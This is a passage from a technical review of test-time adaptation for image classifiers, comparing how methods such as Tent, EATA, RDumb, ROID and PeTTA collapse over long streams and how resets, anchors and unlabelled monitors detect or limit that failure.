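Developers normally choose settings by trying several on labelled examples and keeping the ones that give the highest accuracy. A model's owner can't do this after release without labels from the new conditions. In many published results, researchers nevertheless chose the settings using the test labels, or didn't explain how they chose them.

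Cygert and colleagues compared substitutes that an owner might use. For each method that needed tuning, they tried at least eight combinations of settings, then recorded the accuracy of the combination an owner would have picked using each substitute. These results are accuracies, in percent, for one pass through CIFAR-100-C, where the source model scores 53.6%.

| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | AdaContrast |
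|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 100 test labels | 59.2 | 64.4 |
| Accuracy on the original type of data | 59.9 | 64.4 |
| Best settings on another dataset | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| Agreement between altered copies | 59.6 | 38.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3 | 63.7 |

The worst choice for each method came from a measure close to its own training objective. Tent trains the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, but the combination with the lowest entropy can be the one that has collapsed most completely. AdaContrast trains the model to treat altered copies of a picture alike, which it can do by giving every picture the same answer.

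Some ways of choosing settings work on short streams but fail on longer ones. Tent scored 28.7% on ten passes with settings chosen on another dataset, a strategy that had lowered the score by less than one point on a single pass. Tuning on a long stream doesn't solve the problem if the data then changes. Sójka and colleagues used labels to choose CoTTA's learning rate on 20 passes of ImageNet-C, then applied it to 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C. CoTTA scored 11.2%, compared with 56.0% at its usual rate and 75.8% at the best rate for that dataset.

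Settings chosen using 100 labeled images were usually within one point of the best. At an accuracy of 60%, an estimate from 100 images has a standard error of about five points, so a sample that small is better for ruling out disastrous settings than for ranking good ones. The researchers also drew the images at random from the whole test set, but an owner setting up a camera can label only pictures that have already arrived, and those can't show how a setting will perform after another 100,000 updates.

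The same problem occurs in medical imaging. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) notes that entropy and consistency fluctuate with noise and changing conditions, so settings tuned using these measures perform unevenly across medical centres.

More unlabelled data may not help in choosing between the source model and the adapted one. Jhawar and Wang construct two deployments whose inputs have the same distribution. Adaptation lowers the error from 56.25% to 25% in one and raises it from 21% to 52.75% in the other. Any rule that uses only the inputs must treat both deployments alike, so if they are equally likely, it will pick the worse model half the time on average.

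Some unlabelled evidence can still be useful. *MORPHEUS* (2026) reports that the source model's entropy and the arrangement of its embeddings can predict which adaptation method will be most accurate before any method runs. This is compatible with Jhawar and Wang's proof, because deployments that need different methods often look different. But a predictor that ignores the order of the images can't change its prediction when order alone changes which method is best.

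### Hostile streams

An attacker can send a model a stream of inputs that would rarely occur by accident. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) studied one such attack, Reusing Incorrect Prediction. The attacker can't see the model's parameters or alter other people's images, and can only choose which images to submit.

Hoang and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods for 500 updates in batches of 64, and measured error averaged over all classes. Relative to normal, the attack raised error by 10% to 39% on CIFAR-10-C, by 3% to 64% on CIFAR-100-C, and by at most 10% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C, six of the seven methods had lower error than the source model's 39.4% when they weren't attacked, but none did under attack. ROID's error rose from 28.9% to 47.3%, and RoTTA's from 37.5% to 53.5%. In the recurring test on the same dataset, RoTTA took more than 11,000 updates to fall behind the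 source model, although the two streams weren't otherwise matched.

Each attack targeted a single class, but errors rose in other classes too. Misclassifying every image in one of 100 classes could raise the average error by at most one point, but TRIBE's rose by 21. CoTTA was among the least affected methods on all three datasets. EATA was also fairly robust on CIFAR-10-C, but its error rose by 45% on CIFAR-100-C.

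Hoang and colleagues tried three defences on a simple adapting model: training on stored source data alongside new inputs, keeping features close to the source model's class averages, and mixing source weights back in after each update. Each reduced the harm without eliminating it. Updating the teacher more slowly also helped. The attack relies on the model training on randomly altered copies of images, so giving up those copies could remove the risk but would somewhat lower ordinary accuracy. The attacker must also occupy the stream for a long time, so limiting each user's share of it should make the attack harder, though the researchers didn't test this.

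*Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) presents this attack and its recurring test as two routes to the same kind of failure.

Other attacks require control of a smaller share of the stream, but the attacker must know more about the model or have a substitute model to practise on. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), in its review of this work, reports that a few malicious inputs can substantially reduce accuracy on standard corrupted images. Attacks that damage every prediction, or a whole class, are relatively easy to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a stealthier attack that targets particular inputs and is designed to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged, so an owner who checked only overall accuracy could miss it.

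## Resets and anchors, and what they guarantee

An owner who can't choose safe settings in advance can still limit how far the adapted model moves from the source model, either at intervals with resets or continuously with anchors. But a model can lose accuracy even when its parameters stay close to the source.

### Starting again every 1,000 updates

RDumb, the method the 2023 paper is named after, is the simplest of these protections. It runs ETA and restores every adapted parameter to its source value after each 1,000 updates. Press and colleagues chose that interval using four corruptions kept out of their main tests. They repeated these corruptions at the highest severity, in every possible order, until the model had seen 750,000 images.

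| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

The table makes sense given how fast ETA learns. Starting from the source model, ETA reached its best accuracy on these corruptions after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 125 updates stops it before that peak. With an interval of 1,000, accuracy rises for about the first fifth of the interval and then stays near the peak or declines slightly. Doubling the interval to 2,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, so for this method an interval that is somewhat too long does less harm than one that is too short.

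RDumb scored 38.9% on CCC-Medium, where ETA without resets scored 1.1%. With a ResNet-50, it beat every other method in the paper, including EATA, which scored 35.4% on CCC-Medium. RDumb was also more robust to a bad setting. When Press and colleagues loosened the filter that discards uncertain images, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance at all three levels of CCC, but RDumb's did not.

### Is a reset safe by design?

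Press and colleagues argue that periodic resets meet the need for adaptation over any length of time "by design". There is something to this. After a full reset the model is the same as on the day of release, so its accuracy in the thousandth interval depends only on the images in that interval. Damage can accumulate for at most 1,000 updates. (The reset must also clear anything else the method carries forward, such as the optimiser's momentum and any stored images.)

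With resets, accuracy over a year is the average over the many intervals between them. If adaptation lowers accuracy by one point in a typical interval, it lowers the yearly average by one point. Resetting stops the loss from growing but doesn't turn it into a gain.

RDumb did worse than the source model on CCC-Hard with a Swin transformer, scoring 8.0% against 9.3%. With MaxViT, another transformer, both scored 22.0%. Swin has no batch-normalisation layers, so noisy batch statistics can't have caused its loss. ETA's learning must have done more harm than good within 1,000 updates. A shorter reset interval might have helped, but Press and colleagues used the same one for every network.

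Batch statistics do explain a second case. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, RDumb scored 51.5% on 20 passes through DomainNet in batches of 10, while the source model scored 54.7%. Remeasuring the statistics without learning gave 49.6%. The noisy statistics lowered the score by about five points, and learning recovered about two of them. A reset can't recover the rest, because RDumb remeasures the statistics on every batch, including the first one after a reset.

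*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports the most extreme case. With ViT-Tiny, a very small transformer, ROID scored 0.10% on CCC-Hard, which is chance level. Adding RDumb's resets did not change that score, although ETA with the same resets reached 4.45%. ROID must therefore have failed almost immediately after each reset.

### Holding on to the source weights

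EATA adds a penalty to ETA's loss:

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ is an adapted parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its source value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that parameter over a sample of images. The penalty's slope is 2λFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰), so it pulls a parameter back harder the further the parameter moves from its source value.

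Suppose the entropy loss has a constant slope of 0.08 with respect to a parameter, and λ is 2,000. If Fᵢ is 0.001, the penalty balances that slope when the parameter has moved by 0.02. If Fᵢ is 0.00001, it does so only after the parameter has moved by 2, which is a huge change for a scale γ that started near 1. The penalty barely holds the parameters that seemed unimportant in the sample, and those may matter more in other conditions. It also never resets the model, so if the balance point is a bad one, the model stays there.

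EATA's penalty does not guarantee stability over long runs. On the recurring ImageNet-C test of Hoang and colleagues, EATA's error was 60.4% on the first visit and 59.3% on the second, but it rose past the source model's 82.0% on the sixth and reached 99.0% by the twentieth. The penalty can also hurt performance in short tests. Press and colleagues attribute ETA's two-point lead over EATA on concatenated ImageNet-C to the penalty, which slows adaptation.

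At every update, CoTTA's random restoration gives each of the student's weights a 0.1% chance of returning to its source value. Each weight therefore returns once every 1,000 updates on average, as often as in RDumb, but the weights never all return together. A restored weight is used with others that have moved away from their source values, and the teacher that supplies the student's pseudo-labels has moved as well.

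Sójka and colleagues varied the chance of restoration over 20 passes through each of four datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Chance of restoration per update | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.1 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 26.9 |
| 0.1% (usual) | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| 0.001% | 54.3 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| None | 52.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.5 |
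| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 |

Switching off CoTTA's restoration raised the average over the four datasets slightly, from 51.2% to 52.4%, so at its usual rate the safeguard did almost nothing useful on these streams. A much higher rate helped a lot on CIFAR-10-C but did serious damage on DomainNet, so an owner would need labels to know whether to raise or lower the rate.

ROID's safeguard is to mix in source weights after every update. If their share is m, then

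new weights = (1 − m) × updated weights + m × source weights.

If each update moves the weights by at most s, and a fraction m of the source weights is then mixed back in, the weights stay within s(1 − m)/m of the source, however long the stream. With m at 1%, that distance is 99s. CMF has no such limit because it lets the stored source weights change, which may be why it failed on CCC-Hard where ROID did not.

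Limiting how far a model can drift does not limit its error. On the recurring CIFAR-10-C test, ROID was stable for all 20 visits but far less accurate than the source model.

### An anchor that tightens with drift

PeTTA, Hoang and colleagues' own method, strengthens its anchor as the model drifts. It builds on RoTTA and keeps that method's store of images. At each update:

1. PeTTA keeps a running average of the internal features of the images it assigns to each class. It measures the squared distance D between this average and the class's average on the original type of data, scaling each feature by its variance.
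2. It converts the distance to a drift score, γ = 1 − e^(−D), and averages the score over the classes predicted in the current batch.
3. It multiplies the weight of a penalty on moving away from the source parameters by γ, and the teacher's update rate by 1 − γ.
4. It trains the student to match the teacher's pseudo-labels and, through an "anchor loss", the source model's own predictions on the same images.

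This γ is unrelated to the scale in a normalisation layer. If D is 0.1, the drift score is about 0.1, so the penalty is weak and the teacher learns at nearly its full rate of 0.001. If D is 3, the score is 0.95 and the teacher's rate falls to 0.00005.

Hoang and colleagues tested the parts separately. These are average errors, in percent, over 20 visits.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
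| No penalty or anchor loss | 42.6 | 93.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 42.0 | 92.9 |
| Adjustable penalty | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Adjustable penalty and teacher rate | 23.9 | 75.7 |
| Anchor loss alone | 25.4 | 68.1 |
| Everything | 22.8 | 60.5 |
| Source model | 43.5 | 82.0 |

A fixed penalty on the parameters barely helped. The anchor loss, which resembles learning from a frozen teacher, produced most of the improvement on ImageNet-C. Adjusting the other two parts of the method then reduced the error by nearly eight more points.

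PeTTA needs the average and variance of the features for each class. The model's supplier would have to provide these, or the owner would have to estimate them from images of the original type. Estimating them from a quarter of the available images raised the ImageNet-C error by only about one point. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of regularisation can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

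### Three measurements of PeTTA

Three groups have run PeTTA on CCC, and their results conflict on whether it beats the source model. The table compares their accuracies at what appears to be medium difficulty in each case, judging by the source model's score.

| | Stream | PeTTA | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues | 80,000 updates | 36% | 17% |
| Lim and colleagues | Nine full runs | 22.6% | 16.9% |
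| Sójka and colleagues | One full stream | 13.4% | 16.8% |

In Lim and colleagues' experiments, PeTTA also beat the source model at the other two levels, by three points on CCC-Easy and nearly five on CCC-Hard.

Bad luck with the stream doesn't explain the lowest score. Lim and colleagues report a spread of 2.8 points across their nine runs. If that is a standard deviation, none of the nine can have scored below about 14.7%, and Sójka and colleagues used a medium stream at one of the same speeds. The shorter length of the first test doesn't explain the score either. If PeTTA had got every image wrong for the remaining 37,000 updates of a full run, it would still have averaged about 25%.

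That leaves the software and settings. Sójka and colleagues added PeTTA's original code to Marsden and colleagues' shared codebase and used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 on every dataset. Lim and colleagues used the same codebase but don't describe their PeTTA settings. Nobody has run the versions side by side.

When Lim and colleagues reset PeTTA every 1,000 updates, its accuracy on CCC-Medium hardly changed, from 22.64% to 22.39%. If damage had been building up over the run, the resets should have helped. In their tests, at least, PeTTA seems to have been stable but poor at adapting, and it scored lower than recomputing normalisation statistics without any learning. All three groups agree that PeTTA does far better on CCC than RoTTA, the method it extends. It also beat the source model every time on Sójka and colleagues' four repeated datasets.

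Hoang and colleagues originally reported that PeTTA beat "RDumb" on every dataset, but their version of RDumb resets RoTTA instead of ETA, and does so every 1,000 images instead of every 1,000 updates. In batches of 64, that is a reset after about 16 updates. Longer intervals reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C, from 31.9% with resets every 1,000 images to 24.8% with resets every 150,000, though PeTTA's error was still lower, at 22.8%. When Sójka and colleagues ran RDumb with ETA, its accuracy on CCC was 37.0%, nearly three times PeTTA's.

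### What a full reset throws away

A reset erases useful learning along with the damage. On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with its accuracy in the ten batches after. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, while the other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points, which is more than RDumb's average accuracy on the whole stream.

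After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 updates to recover its previous performance. For the roadside camera, which takes one picture a second and processes them in batches of 64, that would be almost four hours of worse predictions. The resets would come about every 18 hours, regardless of the weather or time of day.

Full resets also rule out any improvement from experience, so they only hurt a method that is already stable. Over 20 passes through four severe ImageNet-C corruptions, ROID with RDumb's resets scored 35.60% on the first pass and 35.75% on the last, while ROID without resets rose from 35.32% to 38.02%.

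### Choosing when and where to reset

Adaptive and Selective Reset, which Lim and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to reduce that cost. It resets when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and usually resets only part of the network. With a ResNet-50 and 1,000 classes, it treats each batch as follows:

1. It averages the logits over the images in the batch, turns the averages into probabilities p, and computes the concentration C = Σ p log p. This is entropy with its sign reversed. It equals −6.9 when the probabilities are spread evenly over all the classes and 0 when one class has everything.
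2. It compares C with a threshold, which starts at −6.2, the value for an even spread over 500 classes.
3. If C is no higher than the threshold, there is no reset, and the threshold moves a little towards C.
4. If C is higher, the method resets the layers nearest the output and returns the threshold to its starting value. The share of layers it resets is 0.5 + 20 × (C − threshold), up to a maximum of 1.

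An excess of 0.01 therefore resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 or more resets them all. The method resets layers starting from the output because earlier studies found that wrong labels corrupt the last layers first.

The method is also meant to recover useful weights after a reset. Between resets, it keeps a plain average of the adapted parameters and of their importance, calculating importance much as EATA does. At each reset, it adds these to a longer-term average, giving the new values a weight of one-tenth. A penalty then pulls the important parameters towards that long-term average, and so towards what the model had learned before. EATA's penalty pulls them towards the source model instead.

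Finally, the method counts how often the adapted model and the source model disagree. When they disagree often, it strengthens the recovery penalty and moves the threshold more slowly, on the assumption that the pseudo-labels are then less reliable.

The table compares the method with RDumb and with ReservoirTTA, another add-on, which is built for long streams where conditions evolve and recur. Scores are percent accuracy, averaged over nine runs per level.

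| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| ETA with ReservoirTTA | 48.86 | 42.03 | 1.15 |
| ETA with Adaptive and Selective Reset | 51.20 | 41.88 | 17.10 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.86 | 40.89 | 13.71 |
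| ROID with Adaptive and Selective Reset | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

The new method's advantage is small on the easier levels and large on CCC-Hard. ReservoirTTA with ETA does slightly better on CCC-Medium but falls just below the source model on CCC-Hard. Resets of either kind also made results more consistent. With ViT-B/16, ROID's score on CCC-Hard had a spread of 8.2 points across runs, which RDumb cut to 1.4 and the new method to 0.6. The new method also kept more of what the model had learned. On the 20 passes through four corruptions, ROID with this method improved from 35.66% to 42.96%. The combination is slower, taking about 0.20 seconds per batch compared with 0.125 for ROID alone.

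A fixed timer might do worse when conditions change unpredictably. To test this, Lim and colleagues made a version of CCC in which each corruption lasts for a random length of time. These are the accuracies for CCC-Hard with one random seed.

| Method | Regular changes | Irregular changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROID | 9.63 | 16.51 |
| ROID with RDumb | 14.03 | 15.99 |
| ROID with Adaptive and Selective Reset | 21.22 | 21.56 |

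RDumb helped ROID on the regular stream and slightly lowered its score on the irregular one. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that a fixed schedule can hinder adaptation when changes are hard and unpredictable. But ROID with RDumb still scored higher on the irregular stream than on the regular one. The advantage of resetting disappeared because ROID without resets improved by seven points, which left less damage for a reset to remove.

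### How much depends on the details

Most of the gain over RDumb comes from when the method resets and how much of the network it keeps. Lim and colleagues tested versions of the method with ROID on one stream at each of three levels and averaged the scores. The full method scored 38.32%. Always resetting half the layers gave 37.93%, and always resetting all of them gave 35.39%, so the formula for choosing the share adds little over always resetting half. Replacing the trigger with a timer that fired every 20,000 updates gave 35.86%. Without recovering old weights, the method scored 37.80%. These comparisons slightly favour the full method, because the researchers had tuned it on 5% of the same CCC-Hard stream.

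With the timer set to 1,000 updates, as in RDumb, the score fell to 7.66%, less than half the source model's score. A full reset at that interval is safe for ROID on these streams, so the parts that carry learning across resets probably caused the drop. Half the layers keep their adapted values, and the recovery penalty pulls the rest towards old ones, so RDumb's one real guarantee, that no interval depends on earlier ones, no longer holds. If the old values are bad, each new interval starts with damage from the last.

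A test of late resets supports this explanation. Lim and colleagues made the method wait until the concentration exceeded the threshold by 0.01. On the 20 passes through four corruptions, its average accuracy with ETA dropped from 36.90% to 28.29%, lower than the 35.88% that ETA scored with no resets. The method had stored corrupted weights during the delay, and it then steered the model back towards them.

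The trigger is just as easy to get wrong. When the researchers made the threshold move faster, instead of more slowly, as disagreement with the source model grew, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell from 21.36% to 4.07%. On the two easier levels it changed by less than 0.1 points, so an owner who tested both rules only on moderate corruption would have had no reason to prefer the safe one.

The method's steps also don't match its description. Lim and colleagues write that the threshold rises when predictions become more skewed, so that a stream with few classes doesn't set off constant resets. But the threshold moves only when the concentration is at or below it, so between resets it can only fall. Sooner or later, the concentration of an ordinary batch will exceed it. On a motorway, where nearly every picture shows a vehicle, the concentration might exceed even the starting threshold on every batch,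 and the method would then reset continually. That failure would be fairly harmless, since the model would stay close to the source. Lim and colleagues found that extra resets helped on the one stream where they tested this. Their method also still led on concatenated ImageNet-C when a few classes dominated at a time, with 49.14% against ROID's 48.25%.

Other triggers have done worse than no trigger. Adding SAR's confidence-based resets to ROID lowered its accuracy on CCC-Hard from 11.81% to 5.29%. *RDumb++* adds two alarms to RDumb, one based on entropy and the other on how far the distribution of predictions has shifted. It beat RDumb by two to three points in nine runs on CCC-Medium. But each run had only one million images, less than a seventh of a full CCC run, so the alarms have not been tested over the length for which Press and colleagues built the benchmark.

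## Detecting failure without labels

Any monitor on a deployed model, including the alarms that trigger resets, has to work without access to the correct answers. The obvious substitute is the model's confidence, since a model that gives its top class an average probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) tested this estimate on models that adapted through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without a reset. Tent's average confidence rose as its accuracy fell, and it differed from its true accuracy by 58 percentage points, even after a standard correction for overconfidence. For EATA, which also failed in this test, the gap was 77 points.

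### An alarm with limited false alarms

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that tracks the adapting model's average error since release. It raises an alarm when that average clearly exceeds the source model's error on the original type of data by more than a tolerance the owner chooses.

An owner will want to check after every batch, which makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. A 95% interval has a one-in-twenty chance of missing the true value at any single check, so over thousands of checks it will eventually miss. A confidence sequence gives a wider interval for each batch, with a fixed limit on the chance that any of them is ever wrong, however often the owner checks.

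The monitor needs labelled images of the original type, and Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000. It works like this:

1. The source model classifies the labelled images. Its error, plus a margin for the limited sample, gives an upper bound on its true error.
2. After each update, the adapted model classifies the same images. The monitor measures uncertainty as 1 minus the top class's probability, and finds the cut-off that best separates wrong answers from right ones.
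3. The monitor applies that cut-off to the new, unlabelled batch and counts the share of images above it.
4. It averages this share over all batches so far. It then subtracts the share of labelled images that the source model got right despite being uncertain. The result is a lower bound on the average error, which the confidence sequence reduces further to allow for chance.
5. If this lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance, the alarm goes off.

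Suppose the source model gets 20% of the labelled images wrong, and is uncertain but right on another 8%. The formula in the paper adds about six points for the limited sample, and the tolerance in the main experiments was five, so the alarm line is 31%. The share of uncertain images in the stream must then average more than 39%, plus the allowance for chance. (Schirmer and colleagues report that using only 100 labelled images hardly changed the bounds. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which would then add 19 points instead of six.)

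With the paper's settings, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%. This guarantee assumes that, averaged over the stream, the share of images that are uncertain but right is no larger than the same share on the labelled images plus the share of stream images that are confident but wrong. Confident mistakes therefore don't break the guarantee, but they make the lower bound too low, so the alarm comes late or not at all. The method has no similar limit on the chance of missing a failure.

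### How quickly the alarm responds

On ImageNet pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches of 32 images for all four adaptation methods that Schirmer and colleagues tried. It stayed off on uncorrupted ImageNet and on satellite images whose error rose but remained under the line. They plot averages over 20 runs and don't report the number of false alarms. A simpler monitor, which used the uncertainties directly in place of errors, gave a false alarm on uncorrupted ImageNet with CoTTA and missed the rise in error on a set of school portraits. When they checked the assumption using the test labels, it held in most cases after a short initial period.

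In another test, raising Tent's learning rate to 0.1 made it collapse on mildly noisy pictures. Within a few updates it gave every picture the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. The alarm probably worked because its cut-off depends on labelled images. Once a model gets nearly all of them wrong, the best cut-off marks almost everything as uncertain, however confident the model has become. A model that failed in fog but still did well on the original type of data would not move the cut-off in this way.

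A slow failure is harder to catch because the monitor averages over the whole time since release. Suppose the alarm line is at 40% error, and a model runs at 30% for a year before jumping to 60%. The average doesn't reach 40% for another six months, even if the owner has every label. Restarting the average each day would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The streams in these experiments were all much shorter than the 7.5 million images of a CCC run.

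The alarm also can't detect small drops in accuracy. With a six-point margin and a five-point tolerance, it usually can't go off until the average error is at least 11 points above the source model's measured error.

### Estimating accuracy from changed answers

Another approach is to estimate accuracy itself, as Press and colleagues do in *The Entropy Enigma* with a method called Weighted Flips. The source model first classifies 1,000 images from the stream. RDumb then adapts it for 1,000 updates, and the adapted model classifies the same images again. Each image whose predicted class has changed counts as a flip, weighted from 0 to 1 by the source model's confidence in its first prediction. If the source model was more confident about an image than about 90% of the others, a flip on that image counts as 0.9.

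The researchers measured the total weight x on labelled sets of clean and noisy ImageNet pictures, and fitted a curve that converts it into accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

With no flips, the estimate is about 76%. If 200 images flip with an average weight of 0.5, x is 100 and the estimate is 47%. The method relies on the clustering described earlier. When a model already separates the classes well, entropy minimisation changes few of its predictions.

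Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 points, with average errors of 2.8 points on CCC and 21.6 on a set of unusually hard photographs. A rival method, which compares the model's outputs with those on ordinary data, had a higher average error overall, at 8.17 points, but a lower one on CCC, at 2.0. Press and colleagues used only the first 25,000 images of each CCC run, so the CCC figures come from before any slow failure.

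That precision is too low to detect a small drop below the source model. When RoTTA first fell behind the source model on the recurring CIFAR-10-C test, the gap was 2.7 points, and RoTTA's error was rising by about four points per visit. An estimate that was off by 5.75 points could misjudge when RoTTA fell behind by more than 200,000 images. If the estimate were always off by the same amount, its trend would still be useful, but Press and colleagues didn't test this.

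A more basic problem is that Weighted Flips estimates only the source model's accuracy on the new images. The owner needs to compare that with the adapted model's accuracy at the same moment.

AETTA, the method of Lee and colleagues, estimates the adapted model's accuracy. It classifies each batch ten more times, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and counts how often the answers differ from the full model's. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, this disagreement approximates its error. A collapsed model may give the same wrong answer every time, so AETTA multiplies the disagreement by

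(E/Eₘₐₓ)⁻³,

where E is the entropy of the batch's average prediction and Eₘₐₓ is its value for an even spread over all classes. With 100 classes, an average prediction spread evenly over ten of them gives a ratio of one half. The correction is then a factor of eight, and a disagreement of 10% becomes an estimated error of 80%.

In the tests without resets, AETTA's estimates were off by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 5.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.2 on ImageNet-C. Some of this error is noise from scoring single batches of 64, which averaging would reduce. The correction is a bigger concern, because it applies the same factor of eight whether the stream contains only ten of 100 classes or the model has stopped predicting the other 90. On a perfectly balanced stream, a batch of 64 fully confident predictions can cover at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the factor is at least 4.6 even when nothing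 is wrong.

Lee and colleagues used the estimates to decide when to reset the model. They reset it when five estimates in a row were lower than the five before them, or when one fell below a fixed minimum. This raised accuracy by 49 points for EATA and 37 for Tent, both of which had been failing, but lowered it by about six points for SAR and RoTTA, which had not been failing. The average gain over six methods was 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 for resetting exactly when the corruption changed.

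### Changed inputs are not the same as harm

Some monitors only detect that conditions have changed. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, describe one that works like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. For each new image, the monitor computes u, the fraction of original images whose predictions had lower entropy. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by

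1 + ε(u − 0.5),

choosing the stake ε before seeing the image. With ε = 1, a run of images at u = 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.4 each time, and nine of them turn one unit into more than 20. If nothing had changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%, however long the game went on.

This is strong evidence that the entropies have changed, but not that the model has become worse. The monitor detects even the mildest brightening, and Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a new mix of classes could trigger it. Tent also lowers entropy when it is working well. Bar and colleagues' own adaptation method trains the model until its entropies match the original ones, which slows the growth of the gambler's winnings, but the entropies can match while the predicted classes are wrong.

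In the recurring test, a monitor that tracked only the inputs would have missed RoTTA's entire decline, because the images were the same on every visit.

Such statistics are more useful for choosing a method before adaptation starts. When Jhawar and Wang reordered the same CIFAR-100-C images, the best method changed in 157 of 270 pairs of streams. On DomainNet, it changed in 33 of 36. They then used 11 numbers to summarise how the source model's outputs varied along each DomainNet stream, and trained a selector on streams where they knew the best method. It chose correctly on 93% of held-out streams, compared with 46% for a selector that ignored order. But tracking order gave no advantage on CIFAR-100-C streams with randomly varying conditions.

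### What each signal misses

| Signal | Failure it can miss | Harmless cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy or average confidence | Confident wrong answers | Harder pictures |
| Disagreement with the source model | Harm that looks like ordinary correction | Fixing the source model's mistakes |
| Concentration of predictions | Errors spread evenly over classes | A stream with few classes |
| Size of the weights | Any failure before they grow | Growth that leaves the answers unchanged |
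| Labelled images of the original type | Harm limited to new conditions | Forgetting conditions that no longer occur |
| Labelled images from the stream | Small drops, if there are few labels | Chance errors in a small sample |

Entropy is the riskiest of these signals for a method that minimises it. Cygert and colleagues found that choosing the settings with the lowest entropy left EATA at 21.0% accuracy and SAR at 11.7% on CIFAR-100-C, both far below the source model's 53.6%. Weight size signals failure too late, as it did when ETA collapsed.

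Labelled images of the original type are easy to insert at regular intervals, as long as the model doesn't train on them. Lee and colleagues compared accuracy on such images with accuracy on the CIFAR-100-C stream. The two accuracies differed by 1.7 points for EATA and 11 for Tent, both of which had failed, but by 46 points for CoTTA, which had not. Low accuracy on the inserted images is therefore good evidence of collapse, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that the model is doing well in fog.

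In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) use a check of this kind without labels. Their method stores one input for each class the model has predicted, classifies the stored inputs again later, and resets the model if the new answers indicate a collapse. With one image per batch, the method had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations of network and stream they tested. Because the stored inputs are unlabelled, the check can show that answers have changed or merged, but not that they were right to begin with.

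### Running the source model alongside

To tell whether adaptation is doing harm, the owner has to know how accurate the source model would be on the same pictures. Suppose fog cuts the adapted model's accuracy from 70% to 40%. If the source model would get 20% in the fog, adaptation is helping, but if it would get 60%, the owner should switch adaptation off. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor can't tell these cases apart, because it compares the adapted model's error on the new pictures with the source model's error on the original data. On concatenated ImageNet-C, EATA was wrong on 58% of pictures, against about 24% for an unadapted ResNet-50 on clean ones. The monitor should raise an alarm in this case, even though EATA was more than twice as accurate as the source model on the corrupted pictures.

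Guha Majumdar and Saha avoided this problem by giving the source model and every adapting model the same batches. Each method gained 12 to 13 points on average, but the average alone would have hidden the few mild conditions where the method did worse than the source model.

Running the same monitor on both models doesn't show which has the larger error, because it gives only a lower bound on each model's error. When Schirmer and colleagues applied the monitor to the source model, its assumption also failed throughout the severe-noise stream because the cut-off never changes.

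Comparing the two models' answers limits how far apart their accuracies can be, even without labels. If they disagree on 3% of pictures, their accuracies can't differ by more than three points, so an owner who can tolerate a three-point loss needs no further evidence for that period. If they disagree on 40%, either could be far better. Successful adaptation also produces disagreement, because it corrects the source model's mistakes, and Jhawar and Wang's proof rules out a general way to tell which model is better from the inputs alone. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) treats adaptation as one of several possible responses to an alarm, so a monitor can raise the alarm and someone who can obtain labels can decide what to do.

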